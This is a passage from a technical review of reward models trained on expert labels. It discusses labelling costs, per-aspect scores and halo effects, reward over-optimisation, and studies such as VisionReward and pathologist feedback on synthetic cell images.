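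Zhu and colleagues recommend soft labels and a single shared model for designers' taste, because they found no sign that designers split into groups with opposing preferences. But in their tests, soft labels were no more accurate than hard ones. This may be because the hard labels recorded each designer's vote separately, and three votes for A and two for B add up to the same loss as five copies of a 0.6 label.

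A reward model can also predict how much people would disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops models that predict an average score and a standard deviation for each answer. Developers could then rely less on the reward when the standard deviation is large.

Discussion helps if experts have misread something or lack a relevant fact. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts label everything independently and then discuss only selected cases. This saves time and keeps a record of what each expert thought before a colleague could influence them.

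Per-expert models depend on each expert having stable taste and supplying enough labels. Someone also has to decide whose model to use as the reward. A design studio with a house style might use its creative director's. Choosing among the psychiatrists' models would mean choosing between clinical approaches, which developers can't do with a statistical method.

### What expert labels cost

The designers in designer TASTE worked for about 145 hours in total at roughly $90 an hour, which comes to about $13,050. They made 21,600 choices (9 criteria × 80 prompts × 6 pairs × 5 designers), so each choice took about 24 seconds and cost about 60 cents. Five designers judged each pair, so a majority label for one criterion cost about $3. The actual cost of labelling was slightly lower, because the hours also covered learning the task and marking hallucinations.

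The DesignPref choices were much cheaper, at about 4 cents each. Peng and colleagues paid designers $15.55 an hour, and each designer made 600 choices in about 90 minutes. The cheaper labels were no less consistent, although the two datasets cover different kinds of design.

At 60 cents a choice, a dataset with as many pairs as HPSv3 (1.17 million) would cost about $700,000 for one aspect if one designer judged each pair, or $3.5 million if five did. With five, the judging would take about 39,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 full-time designers. A large AI company could afford this, but most design studios could not. Smaller datasets can also be enough, since the writing reward model was useful after training on 1,000 pairs.

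Proposal TASTE needed far more time per label. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. With four researchers on each of 45 prompts, that comes to 90 hours, or about an hour for each of the 92 final pairs. At the designers' rate, a pair would cost $88. Most of that cost comes from filtering, since the same 90 hours produced 540 sets of scores, at about 10 minutes per set including discussion.

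Developers can also reserve experts for difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compares experts' labels for 825 utterances with labels from three language models from different companies. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was, so disagreement can show where an expert is needed. But the models may all make the same mistake. If they all rate polished machine prose above an acclaimed author's, their labels will agree and the case won't be sent to an expert.

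### Training a cheaper judge on written feedback

Reinforcement learning may need scores for 100,000 outputs or more, too many for most groups of experts to grade. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a small reward model could learn an expert's judgement from a limited number of written assessments. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments.

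Language models served as the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans, giving each output written feedback and a score. Ye and Benton fine-tuned a copy of the smaller model to reproduce these assessments, then used it as the reward model. At regular intervals, they collected new assessments of the generator's latest outputs and updated the reward model.

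They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that this method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the learned reward} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with the expert's own reward} - \text{starting score}}$$

Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points out of 100, so recovering 80% would mean a gain of about 31 points.

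| Generator | Assessments needed, compared with direct training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | A third | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | A twentieth | About 80% |
| Haiku 4.5, research plans | A tenth | 100% |

Putting the feedback into the reward model's prompt, as examples or a rubric, needed even fewer assessments but recovered at most about 35%. For Haiku 4.5, this was no better than using the small model as a judge without expert feedback.

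The written feedback was more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model only on the expert's scores, with as many assessments as in the most successful story runs, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps after every update. A model trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both. This supports asking experts for more than a single number, but the feedback was free-form, so it doesn't show that scores for fixed aspects would work as well.

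Even the reduced numbers of assessments are large for human experts. A third of the assessments for the story task is about 50,000, which at 10 minutes each would take about 8,300 hours and cost $750,000 at the designers' rate. The cheaper version, with about 7,500 assessments, would cost around $110,000. Choosing the outputs carefully might not reduce these numbers much. Ye and Benton tried picking outputs where the small model's own grades varied most, or where they differed most from the expert's, but neither method worked better than picking at random when the feedback went into the prompt.

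Human experts would probably also be harder to learn from than the expert models. Each task had a single expert model, so there were no conflicting standards, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. It also wrote detailed feedback without fatigue. On the research task, the expert and the reward model were both versions of Claude, which may have made the expert's judgements easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The same expert models also judged the final results, so people might not have preferred the stories that scored highest.

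## Whether a named score measures what its name says

Suppose a design studio trains a reward model on designers' ratings, and the model gives a poster 8 for colour and 4 for typography. A programmer named the second score "typography", but the network only learned to predict the numbers that designers entered under that heading. If the designers tended to rate typography highly on any poster they liked, the score may mostly measure how much designers would like the poster overall.

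People often call reward models like this one interpretable, which may mean that each score has a name, that each score follows only the aspect it names, or that the scores explain the final reward. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) complain that a score of 0.6543 could stand for helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture of them. A name shows which aspect the score is meant to measure, but the score could still measure something else, so a developer who wants to know what to fix needs more than the name.

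Suppose the same poster wins on both typography and colour in 90% of a dataset's pairs, because the better generators do both well. A typography head that judges colour perfectly and ignores lettering will pick the right typography winner in 90% of pairs. Despite this high accuracy, it will be wrong on the other 10%, where the two aspects conflict, and those are the pairs for which the studio wanted separate scores.

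Even scores that deserve their names may not explain the reward. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four named inputs as well as the text of a chatbot's answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how close it is in meaning to the prompt. Software computes all four, so the length input really is length. The reward is

$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f)$$

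where $h$ is the network's representation of the text, $f$ is the list of four inputs, and $w$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned weights. The middle term is easy to read, since it adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of toxicity. But the term before it is an unnamed score for the text, and the last term makes the effect of each input depend on the text. The same toxicity can therefore cost one answer more than another.

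The extra inputs raised the best model's pairwise accuracy from 72% to 83%, a surprisingly large gain given that the network already reads the text. Added one at a time, toxicity raised accuracy by 6 points, similarity by 5, length by 3 and refusal by 2. These gains add up to 16 points, but all four inputs together added only 11, so the inputs overlap and there is no single right way to divide the gain among them. The method also needs aspects that software can compute, which rules out much of what experts judge.

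### Why scores drift from their names

The halo effect occurs when an annotator's overall impression influences the ratings of separate aspects. A designer who loves a poster may give its typography a 9 without looking closely at the letter spacing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on human ratings, going back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, as a reason to have language models judge one criterion at a time.

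A good writer may be good at both grammar and argument, so ratings that rise and fall together don't prove a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model to predict each rating from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If the prediction errors for different criteria are still correlated, that suggests a halo effect. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five criteria, and the correlation between errors averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

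Trained people may be no better than language models. When Sunkavalli analysed language models together with the two human raters of a set of English essays, the raters' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47, and the models' median was 0.19. On another set, the raters' correlations were 0.53 and 0.59, and the models' median was 0.37. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because a preplanned comparison pointed the other way and the results depend heavily on how the analysis is set up. Still, a reward model could easily learn a halo from experts' labels.

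Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the median halo among six cheaper language models, from 0.31 to 0.16. Z-Reward scores images one aspect at a time. A network with several heads can't separate the scores this way, because all its heads use the same representation of the output. Designer TASTE uses separate prompts for each criterion, which probably reduces the halo in people's judgements too, but makes it impossible to measure how the aspects correlate.

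Aspects can also be correlated in the outputs themselves. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely ratings of four aspects correlated with ratings of helpfulness across 21,362 chatbot answers. The table also gives the agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily.

| Aspect | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators |
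|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same. If one annotator's reliability is roughly 0.79, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92. The helpfulness ratings from a panel of three would then predict its correctness ratings about as well as a second panel's correctness ratings would. Annotators' overall impression of an answer may influence both ratings (a halo effect), or wrong answers may rarely be helpful. Either way, heads trained on the two ratings will learn almost the same thing, because their targets are almost identical.

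The figure for verbosity shows that annotators can keep an aspect separate from their overall verdict. But verbosity and complexity describe an answer without praising it, so annotators who like an answer have little reason to score it higher on them. Most aspects that experts rate, such as typographic craft, are forms of praise, so a good overall impression is more likely to raise their scores.

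These correlations can change when the generators do. In the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), the correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.63. It fell to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, where better generators made nearly every answer coherent. A coherence head that had learned helpfulness instead would score coherence less accurately on the newer answers, and tests on the older answers would not show this.

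Heads that share a network can all learn the same shortcut, such as favouring longer answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity score helps a reward model separate length from quality, but ArmoRM had such a score and still needed its length correction.

### Testing a score against its name

The most direct test is to change one aspect of an output and see which scores change. Suppose a designer makes three altered versions of a poster, and experts rate the typography of each. The table shows how much each version's expert rating and its scores from two typography heads differ from the original's.

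| Change to the poster | Experts' typography rating | Head that passes | Head that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly spaced lettering | −3.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Clashing colours | 0 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| Extra decoration | 0 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

A reward model's typography score may respond to colour and decoration but barely to the lettering. On ordinary posters, where good lettering usually comes with good colours, it might be as accurate as one that does respond to lettering. Altering one feature of a poster at a time can help tell the two apart. Experts have to rate the altered versions because one change can affect two aspects. A larger headline, for example, may change both the typography and the visual hierarchy, and then both scores should change.

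Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, put a test like this into numbers. For a judge $J$, an output $x$ and an edited version $Tx$, they measure

$$S = P\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big], \qquad R = P\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big]$$

$S$ covers edits that leave the quality being judged unchanged, and $R$ covers edits that change it. A good judge scores high on both. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect $S$ and an $R$ of zero, so a high $S$ alone is no evidence that a judge measures anything.

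One study tested seven language-model judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that human annotators said should not change it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that annotators said should. They were also about 12 points better at noticing increases in a claim's scope than increases in its stated certainty. A single "overclaiming" score would hide this difference, so a score's name can mislead by being too broad as well as by being wrong.

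The writers' labelled edits in LAMP would suit a test of whether a score measures what its name says. A cliché score should improve when a writer replaces a cliché and stay the same when a writer corrects a tense, though the writers' disagreements over categories would make the results less clear.

Another test compares every head with experts' ratings of every aspect. The typography head should agree with typography ratings better than the colour head does, and better than it agrees with colour ratings. R3, whose models score a text against any written criterion, offers part of this evidence. On news summaries, the scores of six R3 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.26 to 0.41 with people's ratings of coherence, and 0.31 to 0.37 with their ratings of relevance. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.41 means that the scores and the ratings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. The scores are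 therefore related to the aspects they name, but a coherence score might agree just as well with ratings of relevance. Training improved agreement on coherence for five of the six base models and reduced it for the sixth, from 0.46 to 0.36.

The last check is whether the scores support the final verdict. When the reward is a fixed weighted sum of the scores, they determine the verdict. But a judge that writes out its scores may choose a winner first and then fill in scores to match. When Anugraha and colleagues removed the short explanations from their training data, accuracy on RM-Bench fell only from 83.5% to 83.1%. Removing the longer reasoning cut it to 71.2%. Training on the short explanations therefore adds little accuracy, though they are still useful to a reader.

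The named aspects can also miss part of what people value. In *HelpSteer*, ratings of four aspects together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The other 27% is a mixture of noise and qualities that the four aspects didn't cover.

### Rewarding a judge for its per-aspect scores

RightDiff's developers found that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts made it right for the wrong reasons more often. Two other recent methods also reward the scores behind the verdict.

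Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, trained a judge to compare video clips with sound. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on match to the prompt, consistency of sound and picture, audio quality, video quality and completeness, then adds up the scores. For about 9,100 pairs, annotators chose the better clip and marked the aspects that justified their choice. The training reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{aspects}})$$

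where $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{aspects}}$ is the share of the marked aspects on which the judge scored the preferred clip higher. If an annotator preferred a clip for its audio and video quality, and the judge picks that clip but gives it the lower video score, the reward is ½ × (1 + ½), or 0.75.

VA-Judger agreed with people on 68.4% of 1,150 test pairs, compared with 57.8% for the model it started from. Some of this gain came from earlier stages of training. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the aspect reward contributed on its own or how accurate each aspect's score was.

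The reward checks only the aspects on which the preferred clip should win, so a judge can score that clip higher on every aspect and still get the full reward. This does nothing to discourage a halo effect and may encourage one. In the published sample judgement, the winning clip leads on all five aspects. If annotators also marked the aspects on which the losing clip was better, the reward could check those too.

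RubricRM, by Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, does penalise this behaviour. For each pair of images, the judge writes its own list of aspects with weights, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each aspect, and picks the one with the higher weighted total. Training compares the gap between the two images on aspect $i$, $\Delta_i$, with a reference gap:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^{\text{ref}}|}{8}\right)$$

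The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the two gaps point the same way, 0.6 if only one of them is a tie, and 0.1 if they point in opposite directions.

In one case, the prompt asked for an overhead shot of a writer creating stories, and the judge correctly preferred image B. On how well the images showed the theme, the reference scores put A ahead by 4 to 2, but the judge put B ahead by 3 to 2. The judge received a reward of 0.63. It would have received 0.80 without the penalty for reversing that order, and full marks if the reward had depended only on the verdict.

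The reference scores are the weak point. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them after being told which image people preferred, and the researchers kept only scores whose total matched that preference. No person rated the aspects, so the references may also have a halo. Kan and colleagues also gave three language models the same pairs and human preferences, and on average only about half of the aspects they chose overlapped. Several sets of reasons can fit one preference, so matching a reference doesn't show that the judge found the annotator's reasons.

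Learning to write out aspects and scores improved the judges' verdicts. On image generation, judges trained this way beat those trained only on the preferences by 1.9 to 5.1 points. Rewarding the judges for matching the reference gaps then added 0.2 to 2.2 points across the image generation and editing tests. Kan and colleagues caution that the scores are not "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision".

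### What an imperfect score is still good for

The best defence of named scores is that even quite inaccurate ones can help locate a fault better than an overall score does. Suppose a poster has a fault in one of five aspects, and the lowest named score matches the right aspect half the time. A developer with only an overall score would have to guess, and would be right one time in five.

A halo weakens this advantage but needn't destroy it. Suppose each score is a mixture of the true quality of the aspect, $a_k$, and the poster's average quality, $\bar a$:

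$$s_k = (1-h)\,a_k + h\,\bar a$$

If typography deserves a 4 and the other four aspects deserve an 8, the average is 7.2. With $h = 0.5$, typography scores 5.6 and the others score 7.6. Typography is still the lowest, but the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2, so noise can hide it more easily.

Developers can also use named scores to train the relevant parts of a generator. Huang and colleagues used VA-Judger's audio score to train the part that makes sound and its video score to train the part that makes pictures, while the other three scores trained both. Twenty people compared the results on 200 prompts. They chose this generator 62% of the time, one trained on a set of automatic metrics 28%, and the original 10%. The two trained generators used different sources of reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped to match scores to parts.

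The same experiment shows the risk of trusting a score's name. VA-Judger's score for the consistency of sound and picture is meant to cover both whether the sound suits the scene and whether the two are in time. After training with VA-Judger's rewards, automatic measures of how well the sound suited the scene improved, but a measure of timing errors rose from 0.43 to 0.59. When the untrained judge supplied the reward, timing errors fell to 0.34. The trained judge's score may have followed the suitability of the sound much more closely than its timing.

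A misleading name can be worse than no name. A developer who trusted the failing typography head would try to fix the lettering on a poster whose real problem was its colours. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language-model judges often produce plausible output even when they are wrong. Named scores can be just as persuasive when they are wrong.

Checking whether the scores measure what their names say is cheap compared with collecting the training data. Paying one designer to compare 100 posters with altered versions on each of five aspects would cost about $300 at designer TASTE's rate of about 60 cents a choice, and paying five designers would cost about $1,500. Preparing the altered versions would cost extra. A set of 100 pairs should be enough to reveal a head as bad as the failing one in the table.

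## Whether better scores produce better generators

A typography score can pass every check on existing posters and still be a poor training reward. Training moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, so the generator soon makes posters unlike any that designers labelled. The reward model may overrate some of these, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes.

Pairwise accuracy also counts every pair equally, while training does not. Ideal training multiplies the probability of an output with score $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, 63% of the generator's outputs come from the tenth that scored highest before training, and fewer than 1% come from the lower half. Mistakes in scoring the best outputs therefore affect the generator far more than mistakes in scoring poor ones.

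### Errors among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a general argument. If true quality is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality after ideal training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of outputs that the reward model scores at $u$. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the most weight to outputs with high scores.

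Take two reward models that can both tell the better half of outputs from the worse half. One ranks the better half correctly and the worse half in reverse order. The other does the opposite. Both are right on 75% of random pairs, so a test of pairwise accuracy can't tell them apart. The formula gives very different generators:

| Strength of training | Correct order in the better half | Correct order in the worse half |
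|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Light ($\beta$ = 0.2) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Medium ($\beta$ = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Heavy ($\beta$ = 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The last column shows reward over-optimisation. Light training helps, and further training undoes most of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and revised the rubric to separate them. The answers came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In one medical case, two great answers diagnosed an infected clot in a vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers did.

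The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The table shows how often the rubrics picked the better of two answers, with ties counted as wrong, and how well the trained generators did on medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubrics | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
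| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Revised with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Compared with a good pair, a great pair made the rubrics slightly less accurate on weak answers and more accurate on strong ones, and the generator improved. Accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the generator's gains, though, because it fell slightly in the last row while the generator improved again. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences used to measure accuracy and judged the win rates, so the gains may only reflect its preferences. The HealthBench scores make this less likely because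 they use physicians' criteria.

Better rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. With the original rubrics, or those revised only once, the win rate fell sharply after about 60 training steps. With the rubrics from varied models, it held up until about step 160.

Experts' time is probably best spent labelling the strongest outputs of the generator being trained, and labelling new ones as it improves, rather than the best outputs from any source. When Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on 5,000 pairs, pairs from the generator itself led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model trained on another model's outputs can learn superficial features of that model's writing.

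### How far training can push a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, contains the classic measurements of over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests required, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a generator against each one, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model. As optimisation continued, the 6-billion-parameter model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

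Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true gain was close to

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d\,(a - b\log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the gain from best-of-N is 0.8 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and is back to 0.8 at $d = 4$.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall in quality. If a reward model's errors were normally distributed with the same spread for every output, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. If those errors varied as much as quality does, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality. For quality to fall, the errors would have to follow a different pattern, such as growing as the outputs become less familiar.

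Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak true score. The KL penalty didn't raise it and acted like early stopping, since the true score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the decline in true score either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO, and a correction for length did not prevent the decline.

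These results limit the conclusions we can draw from the test in which a reward model trained on writers' edits picked the best of 20 revisions. Choosing the best of 20 gives a KL divergence of only about 2, whereas Gao and colleagues tested best-of-N up to a divergence of about 10. A reward model that selects well among 20 drafts might still fail under heavier training.

The number of labels limits how much training can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

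$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A developer with few labels should therefore stop sooner. The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

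If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing $M$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the gain by only 29%. A small set of expert labels could then be more useful than a far larger set of lay labels wherever experts and lay readers want different things, because extra lay labels only bring the generator closer to what lay readers want. But the 29% is a rough guide, since the fitted curves also include a constant. Neither study used human preferences.

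### A limit for each aspect

When a reward has several parts, each part can have its own point beyond which increasing it lowers quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a stand-in for true quality. Training on either score alone raised this average at first and then lowered it.

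A weighted sum, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, ignores these limits. It keeps rewarding fluency after extra fluency has stopped helping. Moskovitz and colleagues instead gave each score a target, at the point where quality had peaked, and trained the generator to reach the targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The quantity in training is

$$-\text{KL} + \sum_k \mu_k\,(\bar s_k - \theta_k)$$

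where $\bar s_k$ is the generator's average score on aspect $k$, $\theta_k$ is the target and $\mu_k$ is the weight. The weights change during training:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \eta\,(\theta_k - \bar s_k)$$

Suppose a translation developer finds that quality peaks at a fluency score of 7 and an accuracy score of 9. Both weights start at 0.50, and $\eta$, the size of each adjustment, is 0.05.

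| Check | Fluency score | New fluency weight | Accuracy score | New accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.85 |

At the third check, fluency is 2 points over its target, so its weight falls by 0.10. If the score stayed that high, the weight would eventually drop below zero and training would start to penalise fluency. Accuracy keeps gaining weight until it reaches its own target.

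In the experiment, this method beat a weighted sum with carefully chosen fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two scores were correlated, so optimizing one changed the other, and targets chosen jointly worked better than targets chosen one at a time.

Finding the targets requires some measure of true quality, which in a specialised field means paying experts to judge outputs from several stages of training. The search would be much harder with five or ten aspects than with two. The experiment also had no human judges, so it supports using limits more than it supports this way of setting them.

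### VisionReward

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, collect annotations, build a reward with separate scores from them, and use it to train image and video generators. Their checklist has 61 yes/no questions for images, grouped into five aspects, and 64 for video, grouped into nine. Many questions ask about degrees of the same quality, for example whether an image is very clear, clear, not blurry, or at least not completely blurry.

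Trained annotators from a specialised company answered the questions for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, giving about 5 million answers in all. Judging by the description, they were not professional artists or film-makers, but their instructions included more than 10 examples for each judgement. They agreed on 89% of answers, though this somewhat overstates the checklist's reliability because almost every image passes a question such as whether it is "not empty".

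The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions. The reward adds up the weights of the questions with a "yes". They fitted the weights to people's overall preferences, using 44,000 pairs of images and 1,795 pairs of videos. Some weights came out negative because the questions overlap, and the researchers set these to zero. Only 28 of the image questions kept a positive weight. A few examples:

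| Question about the image | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does it show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 |
| Is it not empty? | 0.583 |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.211 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 |
| Are the lighting and shadows beautiful? | 0 |
| Is the human face beautiful? | 0 |

Matching the prompt has more weight than all the other questions together. Anyone can see this in the table, whereas an ordinary reward model doesn't show how it weighs each question. A design studio that disagreed with the weights could fit new ones without many labels. Weights fitted to 200 pairs reached 77.6% accuracy on one test, compared with 81.3% for 4,000 or more. A few hundred expert comparisons might therefore be enough where experts differ from lay people only in their weights.

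On some tests, VisionReward predicted preferences no better than single-score models. It scored 81.7% on the HPSv2 test pairs, compared with 83.3% for the HPSv2 model. Its clear advantage was on six-second videos, where it scored 72.1% and the best competitor, HPSv2, scored 62.5%. HPSv2 scores still images, so part of this gap probably comes from VisionReward's ability to assess movement.

#### Choosing pairs without trade-offs

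Xu and colleagues trained generators with DPO, which needs pairs of outputs. The obvious method is to let the output with the higher total score win. They added a condition, that the winner must score at least as high as the loser on every aspect. Take three images with these scores:

| Image | Match to prompt | Composition | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
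| C | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Suppose the rule is applied to three outputs, A, B and C. It keeps the pair A and B for training because A is at least as good as B on every aspect. It discards the pair A and C because C has better composition and quality, even though A has the higher total score. The generator is therefore never trained on an example in which it should give up one aspect for another.

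This rule avoids weighing aspects against each other, but it would discard the two contract translations described earlier, because one was fluent and the other accurate. A developer most needs an expert's decision on pairs like that.

To train the image generator SDXL, the researchers made eight images for each of about 63,000 prompts. In some 760,000 pairs, or 43% of all possible pairs of images for the same prompt, one image scored at least as high as the other on all five aspects. If the aspect scores were independent and never tied, only about 6% of pairs would meet this condition. The scores must therefore be strongly correlated or often equal, which makes the condition less demanding than it sounds.

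Human judges preferred the version of SDXL trained on pairs chosen using VisionReward to one trained on about as many pairs chosen using HPSv2, and to one trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic. The automatic scores differed much less. On PickScore, the VisionReward version scored 22.61 and the HPSv2 version 22.58, up from 22.25 before training. The HPSv2 version scored higher on HPSv2 itself.

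The result for video was stronger. The researchers trained CogVideoX, a video generator with 2 billion parameters, on about 9,400 pairs. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, its win rate was 31.6% higher than that of the same generator trained with VideoScore, an earlier reward model. On VBench, an outside benchmark, the score for showing several objects correctly rose from 68.4 to 71.5, compared with 68.7 after training with VideoScore. But VideoScore also rates five separate aspects, so the comparison shows that VisionReward is the better of the two without showing that separate scores beat a single one.

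A further experiment tested only the effect of the rule for choosing pairs. The researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX on about 5,000 pairs, with and without the condition on every aspect.

| Training pairs | Match to prompt | Motion | Objects keep their shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Higher total wins | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
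| Winner at least as good on every aspect | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Choosing by total score made the videos match their prompts slightly less well. The extra condition reversed this and gave the higher total. All these scores came from VisionReward, so they show that the generator got better at scoring well on it, which may or may not mean better videos. A stricter version of the rule that compared answers to every question gave a lower total of 4.514.

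Motion got worse under both rules, and the weights help explain it. All four questions about how much the objects move have a weight of zero, and the questions about camera movement have less than 3% of the total weight. Annotators slightly preferred videos with less movement, perhaps because the generators of the time often distorted moving objects. Training a generator on a reward fitted to those preferences does little to encourage movement.

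Requiring the winner of each training pair to score at least as high as the loser on every aspect couldn't fully prevent the loss of motion. Questions about object movement have no weight in the motion score, so a video in which everything stands still can win. The motion score itself also fell by about a fifth, despite the requirement. The generator may have learned other features of the winning videos that tend to go with stillness.

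### A pathologist's feedback on cell images

Unlike the work above, *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) involved specialists, though with a much simpler label. To produce images of bone marrow cells that could be shared without exposing patients' data, the researchers trained an image generator on 2,048 real images of 16 cell types. Many of the generated images looked realistic but were biologically wrong, with the wrong colour for the cell type, for example, or a misshapen nucleus.

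A pathologist checked 3,936 of these images against seven criteria, including cell size, the shape of the nucleus and the pattern of the genetic material inside it. To save time, the pathologist recorded only whether each image was plausible, not which criteria it failed. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and on real images, some deliberately paired with the wrong cell type. They then fine-tuned the generator with a loss that used the reward model to favour plausible images.

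An expert judged 400 images generated before this training and 400 generated after it. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. It rose for all 16 cell types, from 16% to 100% for basophils but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes.

An expert might approve of the synthetic images only because the generator had learned one pathologist's habits. To check, the researchers trained cell-type classifiers on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The F1 score, which falls with both missed cells and false alarms, has a maximum of 100.

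| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

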